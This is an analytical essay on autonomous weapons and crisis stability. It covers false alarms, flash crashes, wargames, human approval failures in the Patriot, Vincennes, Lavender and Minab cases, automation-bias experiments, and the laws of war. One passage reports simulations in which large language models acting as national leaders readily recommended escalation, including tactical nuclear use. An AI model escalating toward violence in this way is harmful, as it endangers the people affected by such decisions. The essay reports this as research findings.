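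During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack, once because somebody had accidentally fed in a training tape. Officers had time to check the warnings against other information, because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. In 1983, when a Soviet system showed American missiles on their way, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. In a fight between swarms of autonomous weapons, nobody would have time to make that kind of judgment.

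### The reward for striking first

Altmann and Sauer also think autonomous weapons would encourage deliberate attacks. Drones can be cheap and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and a swarm can overwhelm defences by attacking from many directions at once. These features are not entirely new, and Altmann and Sauer accept that a cheap weapon is not necessarily used more often. But together they could give a large advantage to whoever attacks first.

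That advantage also makes false alarms more dangerous, because a government that expects an attack has more to lose by waiting. Suppose a government values peace at 100 and any war at less. In the table, *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack. The government assumes that striking first always starts a war, and that waiting preserves peace unless the enemy attacks. All the values are invented.

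| Forces | War after striking first | War after the enemy strikes first | Striking looks better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships and aircraft | 50 | 10 | 56% |
| Swarms that are hard to stop | 70 | 0 | 30% |
| Swarms facing fast defences | 45 | 40 | 92% |

With crewed forces, for example, waiting is worth 100 − 90*p*, which falls below 50 once *p* exceeds about 56 per cent. Autonomous swarms, such as those that hunt ships, lower that threshold, so a less convincing alarm could start a war. Fast defences, such as a ship's autonomous gun, raise it and may make a crisis safer, because a country that can survive the first attack has less reason to launch one itself. But an army can also use these defences to protect itself from retaliation after attacking first.

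Altmann and Sauer apply their claim about escalation only to cases where both rivals have autonomous weapons. If only one side has them, there is no opposing software for its software to trigger.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known example of programs causing something nobody intended comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to a share index, without regard to price. According to the regulators' report, high-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices fell sharply until the exchange's computers halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the market then began to recover.

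A smaller case from 2011 shows the mechanism more clearly. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, while the other charged 1.27 times as much as the first, so each round of changes raised the price by about 27 per cent, although neither program had malfunctioned. The price reached $23.7 million, which would take about 52 rounds from a starting price of $100.

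These cases show that testing each program separately is not enough. But war differs from trading in ways that make unintended interactions more dangerous:

- An exchange can halt everyone's trading at once. As Altmann and Sauer point out, no authority above states can suspend a battle.
- After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can cancel the sinking of a ship.
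- Trading programs meet every day, and small crashes show regulators what to fix. Rival swarms might meet for the first time in a crisis.

Another difference makes war less dangerous than the comparison suggests. Computers can trade until somebody stops them, but drones run out of ammunition, and ships and troops take hours or days to arrive. Two swarms could destroy each other in a minute, before anyone had worked out what happened. Leaders would then have to decide whether to continue, probably with poor information and under pressure to retaliate. So the flash crash is better evidence that a skirmish could start by accident than that a whole war could. A skirmish would be most dangerous if it damaged radars or communications that a country also used for its nuclear forces, because that country's leaders might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

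### Whether leaders would give up control

Horowitz set out his argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019). In a talk of the same title, he discussed both the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over battlefield choices (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). He notes in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can help an army win faster, but it can also make it lose faster.

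Leaders who fear a quick defeat might prepare to strike early, but they also have reasons to keep control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that states will act against their own interests. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. Armed forces want weapons that work, and the difficulty of proving that AI is reliable has slowed the American military's adoption of it. Software could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch sooner.

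These arguments are strongest for nuclear weapons, which are Horowitz's main subject. A president can insist on approving every nuclear strike, but not every shot by a patrol drone. If a naval commander expects to lose his drones within seconds unless they can fire by themselves, he may give up control even though the president would prefer to keep it. Software that gives earlier warning also helps only if people use the extra time, which they can't do if the weapon fires as soon as the warning arrives.

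Governments can also misjudge how reliable their machines are. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. He expects the greatest danger when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious faults. He calls this model notional, and the stages may differ from one army to another. Dictators also have reason to trust machines because robots cannot join a coup.

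The loss of a drone may also be easier to accept than the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may send drones where they would not send pilots. Altmann and Sauer cite a 2016 CNAS wargame to support the view that drones make the use of force more likely.

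Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could cause more clashes but make each one less likely to lead to war. The overall risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose crewed aircraft would cause 10 clashes, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war would be about 18 per cent. If drones caused 30 clashes, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, that figure would fall to about 14 per cent. With 50 such clashes, it would rise to about 22 per cent.

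### What wargames have tested

Nobody has observed a crisis between two countries with large autonomous forces, so much of the evidence comes from games. The most direct evidence is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. In their wargame, human players managed a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had widespread AI and autonomous weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players also switched their weapons to autonomous operation to show resolve, which Altmann and Sauer's argument does not predict. Altmann and Sauer describe armies giving up control to gain speed, but a government might also do it as a threat.

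The RAND players' experience suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because putting soldiers in danger shows commitment. A rival may see less risk in attacking drones that a country can easily accept losing.

RAND's game shows that the danger is plausible, but not how likely it is, because it was a single exercise and the weapons' behavior reflected the organizers' expectations. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), a more systematic study by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, gave groups of players similar crises but varied whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players retaliated less for the drone. This suggests that governments can accept the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew, but the study concerned remotely piloted aircraft, not autonomous ones. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* considers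 autonomous weapons in five hypothetical crises involving the United States. Such thought experiments can reveal ways for a crisis to go wrong, but not how people would respond.

Recent simulations have mostly tested AI on foreign-policy decisions rather than on control of weapons. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, 400 foreign-policy scenarios, and found that some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games.

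These results are a good reason not to let a language model advise a president without close supervision. They provide little evidence about autonomous weapons, because a drone's targeting software compares sensor data with a target profile and does not choose between negotiation and nuclear war. The models also had only the information the researchers gave them, and no one died if they chose badly. Even if a language model always recommended peace, two swarms could still fire at each other.

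Horowitz concludes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The evidence on conventional autonomous weapons is only slightly better. It supports precautions against these weapons triggering one another, but it is too weak to predict confidently that removing humans will cause more wars overall.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

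Rival states have endorsed a limit on autonomy in nuclear weapons, where an accident would be worst. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement.

The agreement between Biden and Xi lets governments use AI to detect launches, analyse warnings and recommend responses, as long as a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't limit conventional autonomous weapons, including those that might hunt the other side's nuclear forces. In a 2022 policy document, the United States went further than the agreement does on human control, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

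This second omission could matter in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* describes a scenario in which a pack of uncrewed vessels pursues a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The captain might launch the missiles for fear of losing them. A human would have made the decision, as the statement requires, but under pressure from autonomous weapons.

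Horowitz doubts that submarines will become so easy to find. Small underwater drones have little power, communicate poorly through water and would have to follow a submarine quietly for a long time. To destroy mobile missiles on land, an enemy would have to track many launchers at once and hit them before they moved. Even so, a government that feared such an attack might give local commanders advance permission to launch, or plan to launch as soon as its warning system reported an attack. A person would still decide whether to launch, but with less time or less knowledge.

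Nobody can verify that either country is following the statement, because it provides for no inspections and neither would let the other examine the software and procedures that control its nuclear weapons. Each side has to rely on the other's wish to avoid an accidental launch. That wish is probably strong, which is why the statement was possible without verification. The statement is good evidence that rivals can agree to human control when both already want it, but it gives little reason to expect them to accept it for drones that attack supply trucks.

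It is unclear whether the nuclear commitment still holds. It was a political understanding between two leaders, not a treaty, and Biden has left office. Neither government appears to have renounced it, and Horowitz still cited it in 2026 as a sign of shared interests. The United States told the CCW in November that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but that doesn't show they reaffirmed the nuclear commitment.

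Countries that are less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are the most likely to resist a wider agreement. Horowitz expects such countries, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to help ensure it could retaliate. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Russia has also announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon.

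### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Rivals could also agree on what to do when their autonomous ships or aircraft meet. Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules and signals to avoid dangerous encounters. The new agreement would encourage countries to tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy, and give them a forum for discussing incidents.

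Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat rams a rival's ship because of a software fault. Its owner may find it hard to prove that the collision was an accident, especially since the rival cannot inspect the software. The explanation would be more believable if the owner had given notice that it was testing uncrewed boats in the area and had reported the fault immediately. The two navies could also agree on a minimum distance between their vessels and, because an uncrewed boat has no captain aboard to hail, require someone ashore to answer calls about it.

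The benefits would probably be modest. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime. Countries would still be unsure how autonomous each vessel was. They might also hesitate to report faults, since the reports could reveal weaknesses or help a rival make its own weapons more reliable. And a country could announce a test to disguise preparations for an attack.

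Altmann and Sauer considered stricter rules that would keep the leading powers' swarms apart and ban autonomous attacks on nuclear forces. These rules would address the causes of escalation more directly than notices about patrol boats. But Altmann and Sauer thought states would reject them as too great a loss of military capability. States may be less likely to reject the ban on attacking nuclear forces, because it would also protect their own.

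## Whether a human in the loop prevents mistaken attacks

Most people who want a human in the loop assume that she will stop some of a machine's mistaken attacks. Formal approval alone does not ensure this. Meaningful human control requires that she have enough time and understand the weapon. She also needs information from a source other than the machine she is checking, and the freedom to refuse an attack without fear of punishment if the target turns out to be genuine.

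Suppose the drone above the road flags 100 vehicles to its operator as military trucks, and 10 of them are civilian lorries. If a clear picture and reports from the area let her recognise 9 of the lorries, she approves one mistaken attack. If she sees only the label, she cannot recognise any of them and approves 10 mistaken attacks.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

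The first was a British Tornado jet, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The system got no reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men on the Tornado.

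So people launched the missile, but they had little information of their own:

- Their screen gave them the computer's verdict. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons.
- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending jet fitted them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
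- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The inquiry used "autonomously" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that software fired the missile.

The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could have held their fire, but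 their training and the rules both encouraged them to fire.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Two batteries had misidentified his jet as an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its findings, which did not explain the misidentification or the violations. The summary is therefore poor evidence about how much time the operators had or what they could see.

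The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the computer was right 99.99 per cent of the time would trust those alarms far too much.

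The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Tornado case supports this, since a crew with better information or more patience might have saved the jet. The case does not show that people made Patriot more dangerous, because a fully automatic battery would probably have fired on the jet too. The published summaries also omit the times when crews correctly held their fire, so they cannot show how often human approval prevented a mistake.

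### The USS Vincennes

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system was collecting accurate data, but the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The first American account said that Iran Air Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the normal air corridor. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Data tapes from the USS Vincennes show that the airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code throughout, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting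 Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Yet crew members reported a signal associated with Iranian F-14s. The crew of a second American ship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that for 3 minutes and 45 seconds after the airliner took off, one team in the command centre was trying to sink the boats while others dealt with the aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that a sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the airliner's flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule crossed a time zone. When one of the ship's guns jammed, the captain turned so sharply to use another that loose objects flew across the command centre.

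He also seems to have assumed that the airliner was hostile unless shown otherwise, so a lack of information counted in favour of firing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

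The Vincennes crew had more time and better data than the Patriot crew, but stress and a false expectation kept it from benefiting from either. A machine might not have spared the airliner. Military aircraft can transmit civilian codes too, so a program would have needed a rule for an aircraft that looked civilian but kept approaching during a battle. A cautious rule would have saved Flight 655, but a rule written by people who expected an attack might not have.

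### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The Patriot crew accepted a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Vincennes as an example in a 2026 paper, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The accounts of the data tapes support a narrower claim, that Aegis had recorded the right altitude and code.

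Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain responded to such advice. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which the researchers made right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

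Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The rate of changing answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias, however, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer on good advice. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, identifying an average of 2.65 of five aircraft correctly when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice from any source.

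For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young members of the public from the earlier survey. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, skill at the task and other differences. Cadets, unlike the public, also paid attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

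This is encouraging evidence that military training might help, although the study cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. The cadets volunteered, the public had answered three years earlier, and no lives depended on their answers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the total includes all of those rounds, many of the rejections they counted were cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

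An older review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make fewer wrong suggestions but leave operators less likely to catch those that remain. Kahn and colleagues also warn that operators may trust a machine too much because they were instructed to, as Patriot crews were in training. In that case the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures.

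### Lavender and the list of 37,000

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Armies that use one can truthfully say that a human is in the loop, but the software has already influenced which targets that person considers.

The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of his report, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and at one point its list of potential targets held up to 37,000 people. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber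 stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target to check that the person was male. They did this even though they knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that reviews took only seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the outcomes to how much uncertainty commanders chose to accept. If they are right, slower reviews would not have solved the problem, because a careful officer could still approve a doubtful target under permissive rules.

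If, as reported, the system flagged 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it flagged 3,700 people in error. A weak check that caught a fifth of these errors, a rate invented for illustration, would remove 740 and leave 2,960. These are wrongly listed people, not deaths, since the army might never attack many of those flagged.

Ten people working eight hours a day could review the whole list in under three days at 20 seconds per target, but would need about 231 days at half an hour per target. The extra time would help only if reviewers had something useful to check. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is a man can catch a wrongly flagged woman, but cannot catch a man the software has confused with a militant, however long the review takes.

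### The school in Minab

The best-documented case from 2026 is an American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. The missile killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

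American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps planners choose and rank targets. The forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Officers reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. There was also an optional step for checking the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

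The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab school strike. Officials familiar with it described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relies partly on Bloomberg. The public accounts do not establish that software selected the school by itself.

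*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti's sources said that the compound had probably been on a human-made target list for years, and that software comparing old and new satellite images could have spotted the new walls and entrance. Even an internet search would have found the school.

Both readings can be right, because people made the original mistake and a faster process left less opportunity to find it. Human approval failed mainly because the reviewers relied on the same outdated record as the software. Maven may also reduce the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This saves a great deal of labour, but it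 leaves far fewer people who might notice signs of civilian use, such as a playground.

### One supervisor and fifty drones

With a person on the loop, the number of targets matters even more, because attacks continue while she is busy. Suppose 50 drones each select a target within the same 30 seconds, and their supervisor needs 2 seconds to decide whether to veto each attack. She can review 15, and the other 35 drones attack without any human check, though the army can say that the whole swarm was under supervision. Four supervisors could cover all 50, but if each check took a more realistic 10 seconds, the army would need 17.

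The table extends the example to four such swarms, each with one supervisor, for a total of 200 drones. Its invented assumptions are that 10 per cent of the drones choose a wrong target, that supervisors catch half of the errors they review, and that they never refuse a correct target.

| Mode | Attacks | Mistaken attacks | Correct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 57 | 3 | 54 |
| Human on the loop | 197 | 17 | 180 |
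| Human out of the loop | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Requiring approval prevents 17 of the 20 mistaken attacks, but supervisors reject only 3 of those 17. The other 14 don't happen because no supervisor reviews them in time. The requirement also prevents 126 correct attacks, so a commander under pressure would be tempted to shorten the checks or let the drones attack unless someone objects.

Supervision works better when targets arrive slowly or the supervisor can stop the whole group at once. For example, she might notice after two bad choices that the software is confusing buses with troop carriers, and call off all 50 drones. That could prevent far more than the 3 mistakes in the table if the drones' errors have a common cause.

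### The same mistake in every copy

Software errors often have a common cause, because an army installs the same program on every weapon of a type. People's mistakes vary more. One operator is tired, another misreads a screen, and a third correctly holds her fire.

Suppose 100 operators each have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a certain kind of bus for a troop carrier. If their mistakes are independent, about five will get it wrong. Now suppose an army copies one program to 100 drones, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the program confuses the two vehicles. The average number of errors is still five, but usually no drone makes the mistake, and occasionally all 100 do. Tests without such a bus would not reveal the flaw. An enemy who discovered it could exploit it against the whole fleet.

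The F/A-18 case may be an example, since two Patriot batteries misidentified the same aircraft. The published findings do not specify whether the software, the operators or something else caused both errors.

Shared software is also easier to fix, because engineers who find a fault can correct it on every weapon, whereas an army has to retrain its operators one by one. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the system, and every officer who reviewed the Minab site without questioning the database made the same error. A human check protects a fleet best when the person has different information from the software. A second program with different sensors and training data could provide some of the same protection.

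### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Some evidence supports Arkin's claim that machines could err less than soldiers. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements were clear successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. People could hardly have done that without heavy automation. On the Vincennes, the recorded data were more accurate than the crew's reports. People also make mistakes that machines don't cause. The Defense Science Board describes a third Patriot incident in 2003, in which the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

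But shooting down a missile is easier to automate than deciding whether someone in a town is a fighter. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told the publication that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets, because armies camouflage them. Neither figure suggests that software can generally replace a person's judgement, although a system that misses targets doesn't necessarily attack civilians by mistake.

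The record of AI advice in actual strikes is also discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the United States introduced early versions of Maven there. A companion article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that AI had made targeting more accurate. These findings count against promises that AI would quickly reduce harm, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

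A fair comparison would require knowing how often people alone, software alone, and people advised by software attack the wrong target under similar conditions, and armies have not published that data. Investigations of disasters cannot supply these rates because they leave out correct attacks and mistakes that someone caught in time. Researchers could get part of the answer by testing trained operators on recorded scenes, with and without the software's advice, and running the software alone on the same scenes. They would also have to count missed targets, because a system could avoid mistaken attacks by never firing.

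Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The command could learn whether these checks work by recording every software warning about a possible school or hospital, the human reviewer's decision, and which was correct.

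## Whether machine targeting can satisfy the laws of war

It might be illegal for an army to let software choose targets even if tests showed that the software attacked fewer wrong targets than people do. The laws of war set no permitted error rate but require attackers to make certain judgements. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must make these judgements for each target or can make them in advance for a whole mission. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined it, but its basic rules on attacks also bind them as customary law, which rests on the general practice of states.

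### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection once they surrender or their wounds leave them defenceless. Telling these people apart can require knowing their motives. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he does so. Gestures can also be ambiguous, as with a white flag, which Belgium and France treat as a sign of surrender but Canada and the United States treat as an offer to negotiate. Under the Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian if doubt remains.

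Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. The rule gives no formula for weighing lives against advantage, and the attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. The advantage also depends on the course of the battle. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal an hour before enemy tanks cross it and almost nothing the next day. A drone can count the people in its camera image, but it can't determine the military value of destroying the bridge from that image alone.

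The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking military needs into account. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Because this duty continues during the attack, the ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own.

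### A radar-seeking munition over open sea

Suppose a commander launches a munition like the Harpy to search a stretch of open sea for two hours. It dives on any radar of a type that enemy warships use to guide missiles.

She can make most of the legal judgements before launch. A missile-guidance radar is military by nature and will still be so in two hours. She can study shipping routes and choose an area without civilian traffic, so that she expects almost no civilian harm. The advantage of disabling an enemy warship is also unlikely to disappear in that time. But the choice of target profile matters, because large merchant ships carry navigation radars, and a munition that attacked any radar could not tell them from warships.

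The situation can still change after launch. Different navies buy the same radars, so a neutral frigate could enter the area and give off the same signal. An enemy ship could surrender, or a fishing boat could come alongside it. A smaller search area, a shorter flight and a supervisor with a radio link would reduce these risks.

### An anti-personnel drone in a town

Now suppose she sends a drone into a town for the same two hours, to attack anyone carrying a rifle. Before launch she can establish that enemy soldiers are in the town and that defeating them would justify some civilian harm. She cannot know:

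- whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his shop;
- whether he is about to surrender, or is already wounded;
- who will be standing next to him;
- whether killing him will still matter to the battle.

These problems are a main reason the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. It adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, which may break the rule against fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared (known as denying quarter).

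Using the drone in a desert instead of a town would solve only part of the problem. Michael Schmitt argues that a crude weapon can be lawful where there are no civilians, but this does not cover soldiers who surrender there. Defenders of the weapon can reply that artillery also kills soldiers who would have surrendered. The Protocol protects someone who is out of the fight only if the attacker recognises this or should do so in the circumstances, and a gunner 20 kilometres away cannot see raised hands. But a drone's camera can show them from a few metres away. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones by signalling to the camera, and operators have guided them to Ukrainian lines. If an army could have had an operator watching, it would struggle to argue that it could not have been expected to recognise the surrender.

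### Judging every strike in advance

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must ensure at that moment that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. On another reading, the whole mission is a single attack, so she can weigh its total harm against its total advantage.

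Suppose the commander expects the drone in the town to attack 20 soldiers. Nineteen of the strikes would harm no civilians, but one would hit a soldier beside a bus queue and kill 10 civilians. Over the whole mission, that is one civilian death for every two soldiers, which some armies might accept. But that strike alone would kill 10 civilians for one soldier, which is much harder to defend. An operator could refuse that strike and allow the other 19, but the commander can't refuse it in advance because she doesn't know when or where it will happen. On the ICRC's reading, she would not be allowed to launch the drone at all.

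The ICRC allows commanders to assess some strikes together. If several munitions attack radars that belong to one air-defence system, as part of a planned operation, the commander may judge each strike by the advantage expected from the whole attack. Britain, France, Germany and the United States are among the states that assess military advantage this way. But the attack must be a finite event with defined limits, so a month of patrols over a town would not qualify.

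"Any and all possible strikes" sounds stricter than the standard for other weapons. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, and the possibility that refugees could reach its target in that time does not make it unlawful. The ICRC's allowance for reasonably foreseeable changes narrows the difference, but the commander's task is still harder with an autonomous drone, because she has to predict what might change on every street rather than at one known place.

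### Whether a person must make each judgement

No treaty explicitly requires a human in the loop. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, which few governments dispute. The CCW experts' report of September 2026 calls for control and human judgement but is not binding. Portugal reminded the meeting that states were not "codifying or developing new international law", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The dispute is therefore about what older rules imply.

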